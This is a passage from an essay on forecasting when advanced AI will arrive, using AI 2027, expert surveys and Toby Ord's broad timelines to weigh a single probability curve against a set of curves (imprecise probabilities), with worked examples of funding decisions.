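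Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂(19)), or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. But the present uplift is uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study, while the average in an internal Anthropic survey was 4. If the other guesses stay the same, the calculation gives spring 2030 for a present uplift of 1.04 and autumn 2027 for an uplift of 4.

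Kokotajlo puts a probability distribution on the inputs, though a forecaster could instead report only that the date depends on an uncertain input. The full model turns the input distributions into a distribution of dates. A weighted mixture then combines this with the results of two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, to produce a single curve. The model does not require a single curve. Someone unwilling to choose the distributions or the weights could run it with many different choices and keep all the resulting curves.

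All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same answer, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident than the model. The agreement is some evidence, because he guessed the inputs without working out which dates they implied. But he made all the guesses himself, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among three people working separately. The authors concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple method's results before setting his own inputs for it.

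His co-authors adjusted the model's output in the opposite direction. Brendan Halstead lowered its probabilities for the Automated Coder, as the first section described, and Lifland moved the dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Each still ended with a single curve, so doubt about the model affected only the curve's shape or position.

The forecasts have also changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A reader's comment on the project's blog quotes his August probability that AI that beats top experts will arrive by the end of 2027 as 23%, down from 25%. By November, the low end of the group's range for the same event was 35%. Such large revisions suggest that the earlier probabilities rested on rather little evidence, which a single number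 can't show. They don't prove that those probabilities were imprecise, because a large revision can be the right response to major news.

### A panel's medians and some looser statements

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of spring 2026 produced a different sort of range. The experts' conditional dates for AGI, 2039 at 25% and 2065 at 75%, are each a median across the panel, so together they describe a typical expert's distribution, not how much the experts disagree. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had a median of 2047 and the experts had a median of 2050, but two groups can have similar medians even when their members' forecasts are decades apart.

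Because the question is whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, each answer also combines a view about AI with a view about the panel. Such questions are easy to misreport. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, because of an error involving a question on which panellists predicted the panel's own answers. Someone who expects 25% of a panel to say yes may be certain that opinion will split that way, or may think there is a one-in-four chance that everyone will say yes. The 25% is the probability that the panel will agree on yes only in the second case.

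Even the definition of AGI varies within the institute's article. The main text sets the standard at a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote sets it at "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote's standard is harder to meet, and a reader can't tell from the article how much the difference would change the dates.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg gives this a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it. The 50% applies to a single date, but the three-to-six-year range has no probability attached, so a reader can't tell whether Legg means an 80% range or something looser.

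Zvi Mowshowitz comes closer to reporting an interval. In response to the November forecasts, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He may have a definite number and not think it worth printing, or he may have no definite number. Phrases like this are common in informal forecasts, and analysts who replace them with a point estimate are assuming that the forecaster has a definite number.

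### When the wording moves the answer

Surveys that ask about nearly the same thing in different ways give a more systematic reason to doubt that forecasters have one curve in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could take over every occupation on the same terms. The combined forecast reached 10% probability in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, and 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

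These figures are old, and their dates are late by the standards of 2026, but the gap between them is still instructive. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for tasks should therefore be the same as the date for occupations or later, yet respondents in 2023 put it earlier. The order was the same in earlier surveys. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the 50% dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. In the first survey, in 2016, 352 researchers put them 45 and 122 years away.

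Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Some respondents named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance for each of several fixed years. A person with a settled probability curve could give matching answers to both questions, but respondents who received fixed years gave later forecasts than those who received fixed probabilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls the effect "huge" and says that experts "mostly seem to have not thought deeply about AGI forecasting".

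If that is right, the respondents may have been careless, but their carelessness would have to be systematic. Random slips would largely cancel out in a sample this large and would not push answers in the same direction in three surveys. The occupations group first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which could bring to mind obstacles that the word "task" does not. Some may also have thought about licensing, or about customers who prefer a human, although the question concerned only what machines could do.

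Imprecise belief could also produce the gap. If a researcher's evidence is compatible with many curves and the survey accepts only one, a small nudge from the wording might determine which one they report. But a credal set alone doesn't predict later dates for occupations than for tasks, so this explanation also needs an account of how the wording nudges people.

The survey data can't separate the two explanations, because different people answered the two versions. It would help to ask the same researcher both versions, show them their two answers, and let them revise, as Ellsberg let people reconsider their bets on the urns. Somebody who had been careless should recognise a mistake and settle on one answer, while somebody with imprecise beliefs might say that either answer is acceptable. Until someone runs such a test, the 69 years between 2047 and 2116 measure the effect of a questionnaire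 and not the width of any researcher's credal set, since every respondent could have had a precise opinion about the question as they understood it.

### The AI 2027 model and its critic

Explicit models avoid the problem of wording because anyone can inspect their assumptions, but they can still turn a guess into a precise-looking forecast. In June 2025, the pseudonymous writer titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examines the calculations behind the AI Futures Project's scenario. Mowshowitz reports in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was of high quality, and that titotal had given the original authors a chance to respond.

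One of the project's methods extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. With ordinary exponential growth, every doubling of the horizon takes the same time. The project gave a little under half its weight to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal objected that the 10% had little empirical support, and that the curve fitted past data badly and largely determined the answer.

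Suppose the first doubling takes 5 months and the milestone needs ten doublings. The exponential curve gets there in 50 months. On the faster curve, each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, so the total is 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) months, with ten terms in the sum, or about 33. If present-day AI is a thousand times worse than this assumes, the milestone needs twenty doublings, which take 100 months on the exponential curve but only 44 on the faster one. The faster curve never takes more than 50 months, however many doublings it needs, because the infinite sum is 5 / 0.1 = 50, so the current ability of AI hardly affects its forecast.

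If we treat both curves as exact and need ten doublings, the probability of arrival within 40 months equals the weight the modeller gives the faster curve. A modeller who gives it 45% will report 45%. The simulation can add uncertainty about other inputs and produce a smooth distribution, but its central input is still the modeller's opinion about the shape of a trend.

The project's case for the faster curve was partly conceptual. An AI that could do tasks of any length as well as people can would have an unlimited horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must at some point grow faster than an exponential. This is a reasonable argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or why each doubling should be 10% quicker. In reply to titotal, Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model. In July 2025 he moved his median for AI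 that beats top experts from 2031 to 2033, partly because of those corrections. The group later replaced the model, and in its August 2026 update it listed the dispute about faster-than-exponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons.

Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the old model's December 2028, because he allowed for things the model might have missed. In August 2026, he thought 2030 had been the better forecast. Three months later, he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027, which would make even December 2028 too late for a superhuman coder. So the model's dates may prove roughly right, or even too late, although titotal was right that the evidence didn't support its inputs.

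### One mixture or three curves

A reader who has single-curve forecasts from several people can pool them into one distribution or keep them as a set. A good test case is a November 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, in which Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil estimated how long it would take until AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. They knew one another's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with those arguments explains little of the gap.

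To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume a constant yearly chance of arrival that fits each forecaster's median. The chance of arrival within n years is then 1 − 2^(−n/m), where m is the median. None of the forecasters made this assumption, so only the medians below are theirs. The last column averages the three with equal weight.

| Years from late 2023 | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil | Equal mixture |
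|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| 10 | 82% | 41% | 16% | 47% |
| 20 | 97% | 66% | 29% | 64% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 88% | 50% | 79% |

The mixture's median is about 11.5 years, and it gives both early and late arrival a serious chance. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning around one broad distribution of roughly this kind. But the reader can't tell from the mixture that the experts disagree, because three people who each said 25% for the first four years would have produced the same entry in the table.

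This matters to the funder from the previous section, who should back the crash plan if the chance of arrival within four years is above 2/7 (28.6%) and the slow plan if it is below. The equal mixture gives 25%, so the funder chooses the slow plan. If Kokotajlo gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, the mixture gives 31% and the funder chooses the crash plan. A funder who keeps the three curves as a set has an interval of 7–50%, and neither plan dominates. The set shows that the decision depends on whom to believe, which is easy to miss when a mixture settles the question through weights the funder may hardly have thought about.

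Keeping a set also has a drawback, because its width depends on which forecasters the reader consults. Without Kokotajlo, the interval for the first four years shrinks to 7–19%. If the reader adds one person who is certain that the milestone is a year away, it stretches to 7–100%. An extra forecaster can widen the interval or leave it unchanged but never narrow it, so a large survey would produce something close to 0–100%, even if nearly all the respondents agreed. A mixture is less sensitive to a single extreme forecast, because one person in a thousand barely moves the average.

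The reader could instead let the weights vary within limits. If each of the three forecasters gets at least a fifth of the weight, the interval for the first four years is 18–35%. This is narrower than 7–50% but still leaves the funder undecided. The one-fifth minimum is arbitrary, but no more so than equal weights, and the funder can see how much the result depends on it.

Track records might justify tighter limits. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. The institute's panel offers a small example of underestimation. In the spring, its median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour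 software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Results like these favour giving more weight to people who expected fast progress, such as Kokotajlo. The simple version of the mixture would have done the opposite. Three years without the milestone lower Kokotajlo's weight from 33% to about 25% and raise Erdil's to about 40%, because the calculation includes only whether the milestone has arrived, not how fast AI has improved in the meantime. It is harder to say how far the weights should move back. Nearly all of Todd's forecasters missed the same acceleration, so their errors are closer to one observation than to many, and someone who forecasts the next 18 months well may still be wrong about the last few steps to full automation.

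## Arguments for and against reporting a set

People who agree that the evidence about AI is thin still disagree about what a forecaster should report. Some favour a set of probability curves, and others favour a single curve broad enough to reflect the doubt. Some critics would prefer governments to leave probabilities of AI risk out of policy.

### Evidence that favours no number over its neighbours

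*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against sets but begins with a good example in their favour. A stranger on the street pulls objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics about such bags, and no symmetry suggests a number, so 18%, 54% and 91% all seem unsupported as probabilities that the next object will be toothpaste. We also know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but in that case 50% is clearly the right answer.

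So a shortage of evidence justifies a set only if the evidence also gives the forecaster no reason to favour one number over others nearby. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce, both of whom Elga quotes, agree with Levi that in such cases the belief itself should be imprecise. On this view, a precise number would be a mistake even if the forecaster had unlimited computing power and the same evidence. Timelines look more like the bag example than the births example, because there is no symmetry between an early arrival and a late one.

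Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, thinks that most people already accept some imprecision. If you ask a friend about the chance of rain tomorrow and the friend answers 0.50496847, the answer sounds silly. Clifton concludes that we can only argue about how imprecise to be. That doesn't seem to follow, because the friend may have a precise degree of belief but be unable to state it to eight digits. In that case the friend should round the number and needs no set. Still, the disagreement in the timelines debate is about tens of percentage points, and nobody there is defending eight digits.

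One can also accept that the evidence is indecisive and still reject sets. Elga allows that the same evidence may permit several probabilities, provided that each person holds exactly one. A forecaster at 30% could then admit that 25% or 40% would have been just as reasonable. But if a decision depends on whether the chance is above or below 28%, the forecaster faces the awkward task of explaining why 30% should settle it.

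### The exchange under AI 2027

After AI 2027 came out in 2025, a commenter criticised its timeline model on much the same grounds as titotal, and complained that it relied on guesses that no reader could check. Eli Lifland replied that forecasting AGI is important, and that a forecast covering all the significant factors needs intuitive estimates of several parameters. He argued that models like AI 2027's are still worth making and publishing, because they improve public understanding and show the forecasters' reasoning better than a vague justification would. He added that intelligence analysts, superforecasters and prediction markets all use intuitive estimates, often to good effect.

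Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues for imprecise probabilities, objected to the third step. Intuitions are only as reliable as whatever produces them, and AGI forecasters get very little feedback on theirs. The event is unprecedented, and well-informed people have disagreed about it for an unusually long time. A good record in other fields therefore doesn't show that anyone's intuition can set a parameter as precisely as the model requires. DiGiovanni's complaint was that forecasters have no good reason for putting the median in one year rather than another, and he was not asking for wider ranges of dates.

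Another commenter took this as an argument against having probabilistic beliefs about unprecedented events at all. DiGiovanni replied that the beliefs should stay probabilistic but become gradually less precise as the event becomes less like anything in the past.

When Lifland asked what he would like timeline discussions to look like, DiGiovanni offered a rule of thumb. If a modeller is unsure whether the right median for some quantity is 40 or 50, and either has no reason to prefer one or has reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them, the modeller should keep 40, 50 and everything in between. A modeller can still reject some values. Offered 2030 or 2060 as a median for AGI, DiGiovanni thought he could reject 2060 because AI was progressing too fast. He trusted this judgement only because it drew on a lot of engagement with timelines research and some cautious projections. A newcomer's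 feeling that 2060 was "way too far off" would not have been enough to reject it.

We can apply the rule to Kokotajlo's simple calculation from the previous section. It started from a coding uplift of 2 and assumed a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Suppose a forecaster sees no reason to prefer 5 months to 4 or 6, or an uplift of 20 to anything from 10 to 40. Uplift minus 1 then has to double between 3.2 and 5.3 times, and the central date runs from about September 2027 to about April 2029, with Kokotajlo's May 2028 near the middle. This range is imprecise, but far narrower than one that allows any date.

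One objection is that the ends of an interval, such as 4 and 6 months rather than 3.5 and 7, look as arbitrary as the single number they replace. DiGiovanni (2025) accepts this in *Should you go with your best guess?*. He says that beliefs are vague at the edges and any formal version of them will draw a line somewhere, but that having to make some choices arbitrarily is no reason to make all of them that way.

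How much reassurance this gives depends on the decision. The funder in the earlier sections prefers the crash plan if the chance of arrival within four years is above 28.6%. With an interval of 18.5–59%, the funder is undecided, and moving either end by five points doesn't change that, while a funder with a single probability of 30% would switch plans after lowering it by two points. But with an interval of 27–59%, raising the lower end by two points is enough to make an undecided funder prefer the crash plan. A decision based on a set can therefore still be sensitive to small changes when one end of the set is near the threshold. A critic can also argue that someone unsure where the ends belong is just unsure what the evidence supports, and that ordinary probabilities can describe that uncertainty.

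Lifland agreed that nobody could determine the parameters precisely and that disagreement would continue, but he did not see this as a flaw in the work. He valued its fairly comprehensive framework and thought it communicated the authors' reasoning more transparently than a forecast without numbers would. DiGiovanni also liked the transparency. He asked whether Lifland endorsed imprecise probabilities in principle and published precise ones as an illustration, a practice DiGiovanni feared would mislead people. He argued that if the beliefs ought to be imprecise, the transparent choice is to publish an imprecise quantitative forecast.

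Lifland's defence works better for the model than for the curve it produces. Readers who can see the inputs can replace them with their own. But they can't tell from a headline median alone whether the forecasters would defend that year over nearby ones or just needed a number to run the simulation. Keeping every combination of inputs also has a drawback. In the example above, September 2027 requires both the fastest doubling time and the lowest bar, and in a model with a dozen inputs, the extreme dates require every input to be at an extreme. A forecaster who finds that far-fetched has to judge how likely the combinations are, which means starting to assign the weights that the set was meant to avoid.

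### One broad distribution

Toby Ord argues for a single curve in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026. Like DiGiovanni, Ord thinks the evidence is too weak to establish a precise date. He concludes that most people should stop choosing between short and long timelines and adopt a broad distribution. Anyone with a narrow distribution must think that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although among equals the other person does so about half the time. Even forecasters known for short timelines often have broad distributions. Ord reproduces a curve of Kokotajlo's that peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050.

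Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, loosely defining it as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years. He uses the forecast to plan. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book project keeps about 80% of its value. He thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to have an impact.

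This conclusion doesn't depend much on the single number. If we replace 1 in 5 with an interval of 10–40%, the book keeps 60–90% of its value. A book originally worth 5 is then worth between 3 and 4.5, which is more than an immediate project worth 2 under every distribution in the set. If the immediate project is worth 3.5, the book is still better on Ord's figure, at 4, but which is better on the set depends on the distribution. Ord remarks that a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. When this is true, a set and a broad distribution will usually lead to the same plan.

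Disagreement among experts is a good reason to consider a wide range of dates, but a weaker reason to assign exactly one probability to each date, since a person could also take the experts' views seriously by keeping all of them. Forecasters usually combine many views into one curve by averaging. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability of arrival by some date is 20%, 30% or 40%, and finds these equally likely. The forecaster's overall probability of arrival is then 30%. For a single bet on arrival, the spread around 30% makes no difference, so one probability appears to be enough to express the forecaster's uncertainty, including uncertainty about the probability itself.

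The arithmetic is beyond dispute if the forecaster has the weights, but naming them is no easier than naming one probability, as the second section pointed out. DiGiovanni adds that equal weights don't help, because there are many quantities over which one could spread them equally. Take the set from the second section, with a yearly chance of arrival between 5% and 20%:

| Quantity taken at its midpoint | Midpoint | Chance of arrival within four years | Funder's choice |
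|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of arrival | 12.5% | 41.4% | Crash plan |
| Chance of arrival within four years | 38.8% | 38.8% | Crash plan |
| Median wait | 8.3 years | 28.4% | Slow plan |

The funder's threshold is 28.6%, so the supposedly neutral average backs different plans depending on which quantity the funder happens to average.

People have inclinations, and most would name a single figure if forced to. DiGiovanni grants this, but doubts that a forced answer describes a person's belief better than an unforced one. A budget office that needs one number may have to use the forced answer, but it would still want to know that the answer was forced.

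### Two bets on the same event

Elga's argument against sets concerns how people act. Let H be any claim, such as that a certain milestone will arrive by 2030. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. A person who cares only about money is told about both bets in advance. They decide whether to take A, then immediately decide whether to take B, without changing their mind about H in between. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5.

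If the probability of H is p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars. Refusing A makes sense only if p is at least 60%, and refusing B only if p is at most 40%, so a person with one probability never has reason to refuse both. If the person instead has an interval of 10–80% for H, bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. Dominance and Levi's rule, applied to each bet as it comes, permit the person to refuse A and then refuse B. The person would then end up with nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed $5, and Elga finds this plainly irrational.

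Stricter rules avoid the problem. For example, the person could bet as though the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the interval. They would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, Elga sees no reason to accept that it supports a price of exactly $45.

One could also link the choice about B to the earlier refusal of A. One suggestion is that refusing A narrows the interval to 60–80%, but then people could become confident of rain by putting on a poncho, without learning anything about the weather. Two other suggestions are that the person should plan to accept B when refusing A, or that the two refusals are irrational as a pair though each is fine alone. Elga answers both with a character, Sally, who cares only about money. Accepting B has the same possible results for her whether she refused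 A a minute ago or never heard of it, so if she may refuse B in one case, she may refuse it in the other.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that maxmin escapes the argument if the person looks ahead. Someone who has taken A will also take B, because that guarantees $5, while A alone has an expected value as low as −$5. Someone who has refused A will also refuse B, because B alone has an expected value as low as −$7.50. A maxmin bettor who foresees this compares $5 with nothing and takes A. But such a bettor will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information. For example, a ticket on the painted coin from the second section might cost $4 and pay $10 for heads. Before anyone looks at the coin, the chance of heads is 50%, and buying the ticket gains $1 on average. Looking would widen the interval for heads to 0–100%, and maxmin would then rule out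 the purchase, so the bettor would give up almost $1 to avoid looking.

Others think Elga's argument fails even without maxmin. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also thinks that Elga doesn't prove his case.

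Many readers will think of a reply that a commenter named Evan made in a 2026 forum discussion with the same title as the paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Evan pointed out that someone who knows both bets are coming is choosing among four plans. Taking only A is best when p is below 40%, taking both is best between 40% and 60%, and taking only B is best above 60%. Taking neither is never best, so the person can rule it out without settling on any probability. Another participant posted an objection written by the AI model Claude, which was that this is the rule about pairs of choices again. Someone who plans to take only B begins by refusing A, and is then in Sally's position.

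That is true, but it is less damaging than it sounds. After refusing A, the person can no longer get the sure $5 and could lose $10 by accepting B, so refusing B is no longer worse in every outcome. The mistake was to refuse A without being ready to accept B. It seems fair to blame this on bad planning rather than on the set.

A better point in the answer to Evan is that if nobody mentions B in advance, a person with a set may still refuse both bets, while a person with one probability won't, however little warning they get. The gain they can miss depends on the interval's width. Suppose bet A is worth S(a − p) and bet B is worth S(p − b), where p is the probability of the event, so that taking both guarantees a gain of S(a − b). In Elga's example, S is $25, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. A person may refuse both only if a and b lie inside the interval, so the missed gain is at most S times the interval's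 width. With S at $25, that is at most $17.50 for an interval of 10–80% and $1.25 for one of 40–45%. For a forecaster, then, Elga's bets are a good reason to make the interval no wider than the evidence requires, but a weaker reason to shrink it to a point.

### Intervals too wide to use or to refute

Very wide sets can leave almost every choice open. DiGiovanni discusses a case from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who compared giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to the Make-a-Wish Foundation. Malaria bed nets may raise population growth, which may affect natural resources, wild animals, technology and perhaps the long-run future. Some plausible ways of weighing these effects favour the first charity and others favour the second. Someone who cares impartially about all consequences and rules out none of these weightings may therefore give to either.

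Critics treat this as a refutation. DiGiovanni instead blames the aim of counting every consequence for ever, and notes that sets can still guide decisions about ordinary goals, since using the pavement is safer than wandering blindly in the road under every plausible distribution. Where a set leaves several options open, people can choose between them on other grounds, such as moral duties. Timeline decisions fall somewhere between these ordinary cases and decisions about the far future. A funder torn between the crash plan and the slow plan still knows which threshold matters and can look for evidence about it.

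In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) makes the pragmatic objection that agents who act on precise best guesses do better than agents who treat options as incomparable. DiGiovanni asks what "better" means, because comparing average results requires saying how likely the various problems are, and those likelihoods are in dispute. His point is fair for the far future, where nobody will ever check. It has less force for timelines, because some milestones will arrive and some funders will find that they backed the wrong plan.

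Forecasters can also report a set so wide, such as "10–90% by 2030", that no outcome would make them look foolish. One argument for ordinary probabilities, in a summary attached to *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, is that they make people accountable, because we can track who makes accurate predictions about AI.

A single event can't refute either an interval of 20–40% or a plain 30%, but many events can test both. If a forecaster gives 20–40% for each of a hundred unrelated events and sixty of them happen, the interval has failed about as clearly as 30% would have. An interval of 0–100% passes every test, but readers can see that it is uninformative. It is harder to catch a forecaster who privately thinks 20–40% and publishes 10–60% to be safe, because an honest 10–60% looks the same. Broad distributions offer some of the same protection. Few arrival dates would count strongly against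 Ord's forecast, which has an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

### What short-run success supports

The best practical evidence for precise numbers is that some people use them well. Gregory Lewis, whom DiGiovanni quotes, argues that precise forecasts on hard geopolitical questions beat chance, and that similar guesses about which actions do good therefore deserve some trust. DiGiovanni points out that an imprecise forecast is not a random one, so beating chance doesn't show that precise forecasts beat imprecise ones. He grants that superforecasters would lose information by reporting very wide intervals about geopolitics. It is still unclear how much precision their record supports, and whether that record carries over to AI.

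A track record measures a forecaster's precision only roughly. A few hundred resolved questions can show that a forecaster is not 20 percentage points off, but can hardly show that they are not 5 points off. If the true chance is always 60% on a long series of unrelated questions, a forecaster who always says 65% has an expected Brier score only 0.0025 worse per question than one who always says 60%. Luck moves the difference by about 0.05 on a typical question, so it takes roughly 1,500 questions before the average difference is twice its standard error. For a forecaster who always says 80%, it takes about 100.

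The skill may not carry over to AI. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. The record gives us no reason to believe the announcement, because an alien landing is too unlike an election. But they think that someone who has forecast AI milestones well is more likely to forecast further AI milestones well.

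The results on this narrower test are mixed. As the previous section described, Todd found that superforecasters underestimated 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts did, so general forecasting skill did not carry over fully even at short range. Longer-range forecasts have been less stable. According to Forethought, the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5 years over a five-year period. The passing of time explains five of those 45 years. The rest of the change, like Kokotajlo's revisions, suggests that the original figure rested on rather little evidence.

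Success in short-run forecasting thus gives decent support to a fairly precise probability that AI will pass a given benchmark by next summer. It supports using probabilities for the date when AI takes over AI research, and ruling some of them out, but not much more. The difference between the two kinds of question shrinks as milestones approach. For someone who expects the Automated Coder within a year or two, its arrival is already almost a short-run question, although there is no earlier milestone of quite that kind on which to test their forecasts.

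### Probabilities in public policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to basing policy on estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that governments owe people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that a probability can't provide one without support from past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record. Insurers have past cases for car accidents, and physicists can estimate the risk of asteroid strikes by combining a theory with records of smaller impacts. AI as Normal Technology argues that there are no past cases or reliable theory for extinction from AI, and that guesses vary as a result. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts' upper quartile was 12%, and the superforecasters' lower quartile was close to zero.

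Scores barely change when a forecaster exaggerates small risks, so track records can't close this gap. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who does too but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first forecaster needs on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. A forecaster could therefore put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, ten thousand times too high, without anybody noticing.

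None of this counts directly against timeline forecasts, which AI as Normal Technology considers more achievable and more meaningful. It objects to how they define their terms. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

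Molly Hickman (2024), who discloses that she works for Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique and long-run events are useful in general and can be useful for policy too. Removing the numbers also leaves officials free to assume whatever they prefer. Ord warns that ministers who hear how uncertain the timelines are may pick the one they like. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as though it won't.

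Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. This is close to what someone with a credal set would do, except that they test policies against only the low end of the range. Aryeh Englander argued in a reader's comment on AI Snake Oil that if the risk is that hard to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, and a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high.

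Officials could also ask for more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die. We have seen only three sides, and one has a star while two are blank. We might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. The evidence confirms a star on only one side, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is 1/6. It rules out a star on only two sides, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. For the die, these are the lower and upper probabilities. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

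The extra answers can show where a disagreement lies. In one study, a group worried about AI put the risk of existential catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had much more evidence against it. The concerned group's 25% would then mostly reflect how little they thought anyone knew.

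Combining the answers of several experts is harder. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while a rival rule gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. Until somebody justifies one of these rules for expert opinion about AI, an official would do better to read each expert's answers separately.

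## Choquet expected utility: how one weight combines belief and attitude

Matching probabilities describe bets with two possible results, but most decisions about AI timelines have more than two. A safety programme may be worth a lot if the milestone arrives late, less if it arrives sooner and nothing if it arrives very soon. When someone's matching probabilities don't add up to 1, it isn't obvious how to combine them into a value for such a programme.

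The best-known answer in economics is Choquet expected utility, which replaces the probability in Savage's theory with a capacity. A capacity v gives each event a number from 0 to 1. An impossible event gets 0, a certain event gets 1, and enlarging an event never lowers its number, but the numbers for separate events need not add up. Suppose a forecaster divides the future into three periods, so that AI arrives early, in the middle or late (where "late" includes never), and has this capacity:

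| Early | Middle | Late | Early or middle | Early or late | Middle or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

These are also the forecaster's matching probabilities.

Multiplying each payoff by the capacity of its period and adding up the results can undervalue a plan. A plan that pays 100 if AI arrives early, 101 in the middle and 102 late would be worth 20 + 20.2 + 30.6 = 70.8, even though it never pays less than 100. Gilboa (1987), in *Expected Utility with Purely Subjective Non-Additive Probabilities*, warned that straightforward definitions of an average run into problems of this kind. Choquet expected utility avoids them by using a method that the mathematician Gustave Choquet devised in the 1950s for other purposes. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, built a theory of choice on this method using lotteries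 whose chances are known. Gilboa started from an earlier version of Schmeidler's work and did without such lotteries.

### From ranks to weights

To value a plan, we rank its outcomes from best to worst and give each one a weight. The best outcome's weight is the capacity of the event that produces it. Each later outcome's weight is the amount by which the capacity rises when we add the event that produces it to the events that produce the better outcomes. The weights add up to 1 because the capacity rises from 0 to 1 as we add all the events.

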